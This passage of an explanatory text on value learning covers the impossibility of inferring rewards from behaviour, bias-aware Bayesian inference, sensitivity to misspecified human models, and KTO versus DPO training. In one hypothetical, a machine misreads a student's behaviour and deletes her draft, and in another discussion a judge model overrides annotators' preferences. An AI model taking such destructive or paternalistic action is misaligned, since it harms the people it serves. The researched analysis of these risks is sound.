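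max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, Ruth might have a reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Say the assistant accepts the coin toss for Ruth with probability q. If accepting is worth 1 to her and refusing 0, its expected regret is 1 − q. If the values are reversed, its expected regret is q. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½. An assistant that decides by flipping a fair coin limits its expected regret to ½, whereas one that commits to a single reading of her preferences risks a regret of 1, the worst possible.

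This bound describes the worst case and gives no estimate of how likely that case is. The proof also requires that every reward function remain possible. If an assistant had independent reason to believe that Ruth does not want to lose money, it could discard one member of each such pair, and the proof would no longer apply. Everitt and colleagues found their result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true one.

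### Why simplicity may not help

A natural way to rule out absurd readings of behaviour is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is how researchers usually get around impossibility results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces Ruth's policy. Because that instruction is short, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Equally short instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example "follow this policy and set every reward to 0". The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

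How much complexity these conversions add depends on the programming language. Someone could devise a language in which the sensible account of Ruth takes a single character and every rival takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions add no more than a small amount, c, to the complexity of any pair. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs come within c of the minimum complexity. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but the conversions are short in ordinary ones, where picking the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

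They prove that, under the same condition, a reward function and its negative are about equally simple. On one reading, Ruth wants money but overweights losses. We can reverse the sign of her reward function and give her a planner that reverses it again before doing what the old one did. On this new reading, she wants to lose money but plans as if she wanted to gain it, so she still refuses the toss. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the description. Similarly, a chess program that picks the move with the highest score plays exactly like one that stores every score with a minus sign and picks the lowest.

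Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that a sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible reading has to describe Ruth's errors as well as her behaviour, including how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolates and why it shifts her price for wine less. The degenerate readings assume the same degree of error everywhere, with none in the first two and total error in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, though they accept that this is not proof.

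Critics reply that if people really do work roughly as planners with aims, the sensible pair, Ruth's aims and her planning habits, might itself be the shortest program for her policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program and something more. The proofs don't rule this out. Even a pair within c of the minimum may be much less probable, since the usual simplicity weighting halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, and ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The reply is weaker against the reversed reading, because the few symbols that separate it from the original depend on an arbitrary convention about signs.

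The critics add that if the argument were sound, physicists could not find laws of nature either, because a bare list of all events is the same kind of degenerate theory. However, a physicist who could predict every experiment, including those nobody will run, would have little left to discover, while an assistant that could predict Ruth equally well would still not know whether to accept the coin toss for her.

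Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not rule out the degenerate readings, although Armstrong and Mindermann's proof for two of the three requires a planner that can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture in which Ruth acts by rote on weekdays and, at weekends, wants exactly what she does.

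### Where normative assumptions might come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They relate this to Hume's argument that facts alone never entail what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assuming a normative framework only moves the gap between facts and values, since even treating values as a utility function is a normative commitment. Designers who think a framework is neutral should take this objection seriously, but an assistant can still use assumptions that Ruth would accept.

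*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds that produce exactly the same record of a person but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the record must give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More of the same data doesn't change this, but other information can, most obviously a reliable statement from the person about what they prefer.

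It is hard to establish that Ruth's statement is reliable, because speech is also behaviour. She might say "I want my savings to grow" because she wants that, or because her planner makes her say it whatever she wants. To take her at her word, an assistant must assume that she usually knows what she wants and reports it honestly. This assumption is modest, but it sometimes fails. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

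Shared judgements about what counts as an error are another source of information. Most people would call anchoring a mistake and paying more for better chocolate a matter of taste, although the difference is not visible in purchase records. They agree less about the Allais choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer can therefore rely on common judgement more safely for anchoring than for Ruth's coin toss or her watch.

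Programmers often bring in such judgements without noticing. Suppose they build a filter for clickbait, meaning posts that people click on but do not really want to see. They choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases and correct the filter when its results look wrong. At each stage they use their own sense of what readers want. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that programmers who correct "bugs" in value-learning systems are often putting in their own preferences.

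A machine could also use people's preferences about their own preferences. If Ruth wishes she did not care about watches, the assistant could treat her interest in them as a mistake by her own standard. It would still have to assume that the wish should count for more than the interest. It would also have to infer the wish from what she says or does, which may show only that she is embarrassed about the watch. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the related case of a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An AI system might correctly infer both the desire and the false belief and still have to decide whether to help him smoke.

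### People do read each other's wants

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who read each other successfully must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A waiter who sees a customer wave at him and point to an empty glass assumes that she wants a drink. He doesn't consider that she might want to stay thirsty and be acting against that wish.

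This answer implies that usable assumptions exist and that nearly everyone has them, which is an important concession to the critics. A designer might give a machine these assumptions by training it on people's judgements of what others want. But agreement among people does not guarantee that they are right, since observers who share a mistaken assumption would also agree. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) judged its algorithms by comparing their inferences with people's and called for alternatives to that standard.

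### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns what a person does, so it need not limit an observer who also knows how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand. She calls his bet, which ends the hand.

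If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is below half, she wants him to win. She calls in both cases, but the procedures reveal opposite wants. This inference works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that looking inside the algorithm avoids the theorem's limit, but only with a normative assumption about which internal states count as preferences.

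This problem arises in practice with brain recordings. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024) describes classifiers that reliably estimate people's preferences among images from their brain responses. The classifiers are judged against people's own reports, which do not always match the preferences inferred from the brain. When the two conflict, the recording cannot show which one the person wants an assistant to follow. Knowledge of the brain could still rule out many planners, including one that makes Ruth aim at the opposite of everything she wants. This may reduce how much a designer has to assume, but it cannot remove the need for assumptions.

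### How much a few assumptions can do

More recently, researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and studied how little a machine needs to assume. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from tasks in which the reward is already known. An assistant could have Ruth play a game for points, measure how strongly she overweights losses, and use that to interpret how she handles her savings. It would have to assume that she plays for the points and that she makes the same errors in both settings. The second assumption is risky, since the students in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment showed more present bias about work than about money.

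Economists sometimes start with a known reward and use people's choices to infer what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player who is serving and whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Her choices can reveal what she expects to happen after each serve if the reward is fixed and there are some limits on the form her beliefs can take. Few people would dispute that she wants to win, but Ruth's reasons for buying a watch are much harder to specify in advance.

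An observer can infer more about what a person wants by making stronger assumptions about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can generally recover only her preferred action in each situation, not how she ranks the others. If it assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, it can limit its error about the whole reward function, and the limit depends on how often she visits each situation. But to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, she would need to know exactly what every action is worth, which someone who is still learning does not.

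A model can also fit a person's behaviour well when it is wrong about how they choose. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if we assume that people choose with Boltzmann-style randomness, then for any policy that gives every action at least a small probability, there is a reward function that explains it. If Ruth does not choose that way, the method still returns a precise answer, but it may not be what she wants. A close fit to her past behaviour is therefore no evidence that the assumption about how she chooses is correct.

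### Whether there is a true reward function to find

All these replies assume that Ruth has a reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges that assumption, arguing that people have limited capacity to reason, hold values they cannot always compare, and construct preferences as they go. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, another Alignment Forum post, treats preferences as something an observer ascribes to a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. The post proposes using the preference stance to work out what would satisfy the person instead.

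If this view is right, an assistant that cannot find Ruth's true reward function may not be missing any fact about her. Its task is no easier, though, because it still has to accept or refuse the coin toss, and its designer has to decide which account of Ruth it should act on.

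## Learning preferences with a model of human bias

If a designer specifies which errors a person might be making, inferring what the person wants becomes an ordinary statistical problem. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the designer's view of what counts as an error is a normative assumption that the person's behaviour cannot confirm. But given that assumption, a machine can learn a good deal from choices that would otherwise look like noise.

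### Inference by Bayes' rule

The designer first lists the reward functions the person might have and gives each a prior probability. For each one, he works out how someone with that reward function and the assumed bias would behave. The machine then observes what she does and raises the probability of the reward functions that predicted it well:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / sum of P(behaviour | R′) × P(R′) over all candidates R′.

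In the example of Ruth's savings, suppose that spending the 300 is worth 1 to her, that keeping it is worth either 1.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 3. One model of her has no bias, and the other has present bias. On the first of the month, present bias multiplies both rewards by 0.7. On the tenth, when she can spend at once, it multiplies only the reward for saving by 0.7.

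| Model of Ruth | Worth of keeping the money | Sets it aside on the 1st | Takes it out on the 10th | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.3 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| No bias | 0.7 | 29% | 71% | 21% |
| Present bias | 1.3 | 65% | 57% | 37% |
| Present bias | 0.7 | 35% | 82% | 29% |

Under the unbiased model, both reward functions predict Ruth's month equally well, so the odds stay even no matter how long the machine watches her. Under the biased model, the probability that she values saving more than spending rises to 56% after one month, 83% after six and 96% after a year, because someone who preferred to spend would rarely have set the money aside. A designer who does not know how strong the bias is can treat it as another unknown and assign a prior probability to each combination of reward function and bias strength.

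### The walker and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, applies this method to a simulated person looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route towards the cafe, but goes into the farther doughnut shop when she passes it. A rational person would not do this whichever food she preferred, because if she had wanted doughnuts she would have gone to the nearer branch.

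The walker discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 19. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start, and the cafe is 7 steps away. At the start, the cafe counts for 19/8, or about 2.4, and the nearer doughnut for 10/5, or 2, so she heads for the cafe. Her route passes one step from the other doughnut shop when the cafe is still 3 steps away. At that point the cafe counts for 19/4, or 4.75, and the doughnut for 10/2, or 5, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

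An observer can use her route to estimate how much she values the cafe. She would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop if the cafe had been worth less than 16, and walked past the second one if it had been worth more than 20. If she has this bias and chooses without error, the cafe must be worth between 16 and 20, so she prefers it to the doughnut she ate.

Economists would call this walker naive because she does not foresee her own change of mind. A sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the second shop. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's program inferred the walker's type, tastes, beliefs, discounting and degree of random error together. It often found several plausible explanations. For example, if the noodle shop was closed, a walker who took the long route might have been avoiding temptation, or she might have wanted noodles and not known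 the shop was closed.

They then compared the program's inferences with people's. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and ate at the cafe once, after taking the long route there. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human subjects thought she did. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as random error. In another test, 120 subjects who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated several explanations of her route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. Subjects who knew nothing about her tastes or knowledge more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one of the doughnut shops, and the program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency.

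The agreement on the first test is weaker than it looks. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the subjects may have been evenly split, and the program's 59% depends on the assumed amount of random error. But the tests show that people readily attribute a choice to temptation, even when the walker chose the tempting option more often.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Present bias is only one of many biases. To compare several, Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, which defines rational planning in reinforcement learning. The value V of a situation s is what a person can expect to gain from there on if she always acts for the best:

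V(s) = max over actions a of the sum over next situations s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each action, she takes every possible next situation and adds the reward for getting there to the value V of being there, multiplied by a discount factor γ. She weights each result by the probability of that situation, adds them up, and chooses the action with the highest total. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan, Critch and Dragan modeled eight kinds of irrational person by changing one part of the equation at a time.

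| Part of the equation | Bias | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Better actions are only more likely |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to a power n, then rescale |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Shift probability towards good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Compress gains and losses, and give losses a different weight |
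| Sum of present reward and future value | Extremal | Count the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopia, in two versions | Lower γ, or plan only a few steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discount steeply at first and gently later |

With the illusion of control, for example, an n of 2 turns chances of 80% and 20% into 94% and 6%, so the person acts as if the more likely outcome were nearly certain.

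They tested these people in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three of the situations carried a reward, which could take any of four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The machine watched up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly. It was scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. The loss is 4.16 if the machine learns nothing and leaves all 64 candidates equally likely, and 0 if it is certain of the right answer.

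When the machine treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could score worse than if it had ignored her behaviour, because log loss punishes confident mistakes. A machine that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9. In a separate grid environment, a person who planned only a few steps ahead went to a small nearby reward because she could not foresee reaching a larger one. A machine that assumed she was choosing between the two would infer that she valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

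A roughly correct model of the bias often did better than the Boltzmann assumption, both when the machine was given the kind of bias but not its strength and when it assumed the wrong one of the two versions of myopia. Ruth's assistant might therefore do better by assuming some present bias, even if it has to guess how much.

### Why biased people can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a machine with the correct model of a person's bias can learn more about that person's rewards from 30 actions than it would from 30 of a rational person's actions. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias. They had expected rational people to reveal the most. Optimism helped most, followed by a setting of the illusion of control in which people underrate their control. Many other settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

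In their driving simulation, a driver's bias can help the machine learn her preferences. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, and also wants to keep up her speed. The machine does not know which of four weights she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the machine learns nothing about it from her driving. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she also merges when she cares little about speed, but when she cares enough, she tries to overtake the front car and runs off the road. The machine can therefore infer more about the weight when she plans less far ahead.

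With four equally likely weights, a machine that learns nothing has a log loss of 1.39. The loss was still 1.38 after the machine watched the driver who planned seven steps ahead, but it fell to 0.69 after the machine watched the one who planned three steps ahead, as if it had ruled out two of the four weights. A second inference method, which produces a single best estimate, also did better with short-sighted drivers. But its search started from the true answer, so the result is weak evidence that it would have found that answer unaided.

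Random error can also make preferences easier to learn. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes the second option, whatever its value. A Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the three cases apart. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. How they trade one kind of mistake against another is easier to learn when the decisions are more uncertain, because clear-cut cases don't force them to make that trade. The prospect type may have been the exception because such a person plans perfectly for distorted rewards, so her behaviour need not vary with what she wants any more than a rational person's does.

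All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a real person, and has no independent record of that person's reward function to check the machine's answer against. The benefit also depends on the machine having a precise model of the bias. They suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which could work for tasks with no real consequences but would be unsuitable for driving.

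### How much a wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a result in each direction. The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to steer. For any record of such actions and any model, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is much more likely to take actions within a tiny range around the recorded ones, a bias that real people are unlikely to have.

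The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not make her choose vanilla more often. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person,

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for her actions are from the true ones, and c how sharply her behaviour depends on her reward. Halving the divergence then halves the worst error she need expect from the machine. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in some simple navigation problems.

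For some biases they also put a limit on the divergence itself, but the limit for short-sightedness is too loose to be very useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, their formula gives a limit of 360. Even a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to actions the person always took would have a divergence of only 14.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They had ten people play a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to copy these players and treated it as the true person. They then mixed more and more of the copied behaviour into a model of a near-perfect player. The closer the model came to the players, the more accurately the machine inferred where they were trying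 to land. However, the machine had to infer only one number, the landing position, and a person's wants are harder to summarise.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models of human behavior still lead to a usable reward function. If a machine assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward function unusable. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, and takes every action occasionally. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the machine's only error is in the value of beta. A present-biased Ruth doesn't meet even the weaker condition on the tenth of the month, when she usually takes the option that is worse by her own long-run standard.

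With any of the common models, assuming the wrong discount factor can produce wrong estimates of what a person wants. Suppose a woman halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, and chooses between something worth 10 today and something worth 15 tomorrow. The second is worth 7.5 to her now, 2.5 less than the first. An observer who knows the value of the first option can estimate that gap from how often she chooses each. If he assumes a discount factor of 0.9, he will solve 10 − 0.9x = 2.5 and conclude that the second is worth 8.3. If both are later available on the same day, an assistant relying on this estimate will choose the first for her, though she would prefer the second.

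These results treat any difference in the ranking of policies, however slight, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this standard with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if both rank all policies alike. They still concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They also criticised the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues. Doubling every reward can produce a huge squared distance without changing the person's preferences, and two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are close together even though they lead to opposite behaviour.

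The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong, and Hong and colleagues found that it mostly did not for a few natural biases in small environments. For an assistant that manages someone's savings, the possible errors matter more than that finding, because nobody can check the person's true reward function to see whether theirs is a harmless case.

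### Learning the bias from data

Instead of assuming a particular human bias, a designer might have the machine learn the bias along with the preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk of assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but she underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

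To get round the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the machine knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. They trained a neural network planner to produce a policy from a map and a reward function. Once the network could reproduce the person's behaviour, they held it fixed and adjusted the reward until its output matched the person's behaviour on a new map.

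The tests used 12 simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Six of them, one rational and five with different biases, made no random errors. The other six were the same people with random errors added. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| How the machine modelled the person | Average score |
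|---|---|
| Learned her planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed she was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed she was perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the results depended on the assumption of near-rationality. Without it, the network was better at predicting behaviour. For the rational person, it predicted 72% of her actions on new maps, compared with 62 to 64% for the two successful methods. But the reward function it inferred was almost worthless, which illustrates the impossibility theorem.

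Learning the planner also lowered scores, because a neural network plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-rationality, the score for the rational person rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this conclusion for the five people who were biased but made no random errors, since the exact planner did better with all of them too. It did much worse with most of the people who made random errors, and it averaged only 72% over all 12 people. Shah and colleagues recommended an approach between assuming particular biases and learning everything from data. They had no human subjects, and they doubted their assumption that people make the same errors across tasks.

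### Giving suspect answers less weight

RLHF needs a simpler remedy, because developers who train a chatbot on many thousands of comparisons cannot model each annotator's planning. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann formula but give each comparison its own beta. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the answer the annotator preferred reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

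β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which beta falls to one half and k sets how abruptly it falls. In their main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with a D of 0.3 therefore had a beta of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.7 had a beta of about 0.0001. At a beta near 0 the formula predicts an even split, so the comparison has almost no effect on the reward function.

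They tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to provoke 29 biases. For each problem, they paired the least biased answer with the most biased one. They then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, fitted a reward function to these preferences and trained a small language model on it. The trained model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. Without this training, the same model did so 42.4% of the time, and with a fixed beta, the rate fell to about 1.8%.

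No fixed beta could have prevented that collapse. If three comparisons in four favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward function scores it higher by ln 3 / β, or 1.1 at a beta of 1 and 2.2 at a beta of 0.5. Changing beta rescales this gap but doesn't reverse it. Basing beta on the chosen answer also matters. On a second, much smaller set of problems, Horter and colleagues lowered beta according to how tempting the question was, whichever answer the annotator had picked. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed beta, compared with 54.6% when the judge scored only the chosen answer.

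Most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge. On held-out CogBias problems, the judge rated the biased answer as more biased 82.2% of the time. Ignoring the simulated annotators' preferences and always choosing the answer the judge rated less biased would have done better than the trained model, which scored 67.6%. When Horter and colleagues split the preferences evenly, so that they carried no information about which answer was right, the trained model reached 82.7%, almost the same as the judge. Real annotators would also know things that the judge did not, but the experiment cannot show how well the method preserves that knowledge.

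The results for individual biases fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-beta model for the 21 biases that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, and by no more than 1 point for the four on which the judge performed close to chance. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, so Horter and colleagues reversed its scores for those after checking it against 20 problems of each type with known answers. A stronger judge might need less correction. The much more capable model they used on the smaller set recognised the biased answer 98% of the time. The trained model still chose the right answer in only 49.2% of cases, and its lead over the untrained model could have been due to chance because the test had only 21 problems.

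This method ignores biased choices, whereas the walker's observer learns from them. It also needs somebody to say which choices are biased. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That defence is reasonable for a probability puzzle with a provable answer. But suppose annotators compare two pieces of advice about Ruth's coin toss and prefer the one that tells her to refuse. A judge that has learned about loss aversion from textbooks may discount their answers, although they may simply think that losing 100 would be worse than winning 120 would be good. If the advice is about which watch she should buy, there is no provable answer to check the judge against.

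## Systems built on human biases or trained to copy them

The methods described so far model a person's biases to work out what the person wants. Biases enter AI systems in other ways too. Some developers train language models with a formula from prospect theory, though the finished model isn't necessarily loss-averse. Researchers have also trained models to predict what people choose in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. Many ordinary language models show unintended biases when they give advice or shop for someone.

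An assistant trained on Ruth's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks with the prospect-theory formula will learn to refuse the coin toss only if she marks down answers that recommend such gambles. That is because the formula affects how much the assistant learns from each mark and contains nothing about money. A model that predicts Ruth's choices would assign a high probability to her refusing, but that would not mean she is right to refuse. An assistant with biases of its own might refuse just because "refuse" came first in its list of options.

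### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its loss function, the measure of poor performance that training reduces, on Kahneman and Tversky's account of gains and losses. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers that someone has marked good or bad. Its main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same question and a judgement of which is better. DPO assumes that people judge by the Boltzmann formula, and it trains the model without first fitting a separate reward function.

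To apply prospect theory to an answer, Ethayarajh and colleagues needed a quantity to take the place of money. They used

r = log [probability of the answer under the model in training / its probability under the reference model],

where the reference model is usually a copy from before this training began. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is 0.69, and if it has halved it, r is −0.69. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over all the answers the model would now give. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the copy. An answer counts as a gain if its own r is above this average.

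The next step would be to put r − z₀ into the prospect-theory formula in place of a sum of money won or lost. But the formula's exponent makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic curve, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), which also flattens in both directions. They replaced the single loss-aversion coefficient with two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. The value of an answer is then

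λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) if someone marked it good,
λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) if someone marked it bad,

and the loss is the weight minus this value, averaged over all the marked answers. Beta, yet another quantity of that name, sets how quickly the curve flattens. With the usual beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1, a good answer at the reference point has a value of 0.5. If its r is 10 above the reference point the value is 0.73, and at 20 above it is 0.88, so the first 10 units add 0.23 and the next 10 add 0.15.

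KTO's logistic curve has the same shape on both sides of the reference point, so any loss aversion has to come from the weights on good and bad answers. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, whereas most published estimates for people put more weight on losses than on gains.

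### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods on seven language models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 billion to 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. GPT-4 then judged whether the trained model's answers were better than answers from the original data. KTO did about as well as DPO at every size when the models were first trained to imitate good answers, as is usual. Without that stage, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

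KTO can also work with less balanced data. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the good answers and raised the weight of the rest. In another test, they gave it only one answer per question, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO's answers won 63% of their comparisons and DPO's won 60%, though each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

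They also changed parts of the formula one at a time, using a model with about 7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
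| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-shaped curve both helped. But counting bad answers double, which is close to the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, lowered scores by 22 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting bad answers more heavily may suit tasks where avoiding bad output matters most, such as preventing toxic language.

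Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family of "human-aware losses", which also includes DPO and PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. They suggest that these methods work partly because they belong to this family. In their experiments, members did at least as well as the two non-members they tested, although the gap was significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more. But the definition is loose. It requires a reference point and a value that never falls as r rises, but it doesn't require the curve to flatten or losses to count for more than gains, so the straight-line version that scored 6.1 seems to qualify. They conclude that no loss in the family is best everywhere and that developers should choose one to suit the task.

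KTO's success also has an explanation that involves no psychology. Far from the reference point the logistic curve is nearly flat, so an answer there hardly changes the model. If an answer is marked good but its β × (r − z₀) is −5, meaning the model now gives it a very low probability, it influences training about one thirty-eighth as much as it would at the reference point. DPO learns most from the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. If those pairs are mislabelled, DPO learns errors that KTO would mostly ignore. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and add that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

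They prove a related result about annotators who disagree. Suppose 60% prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. With a beta of 0.1, DPO ends up favouring the minority's answer if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to produce that answer as the other. Under the same conditions, a KTO update with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's answer.

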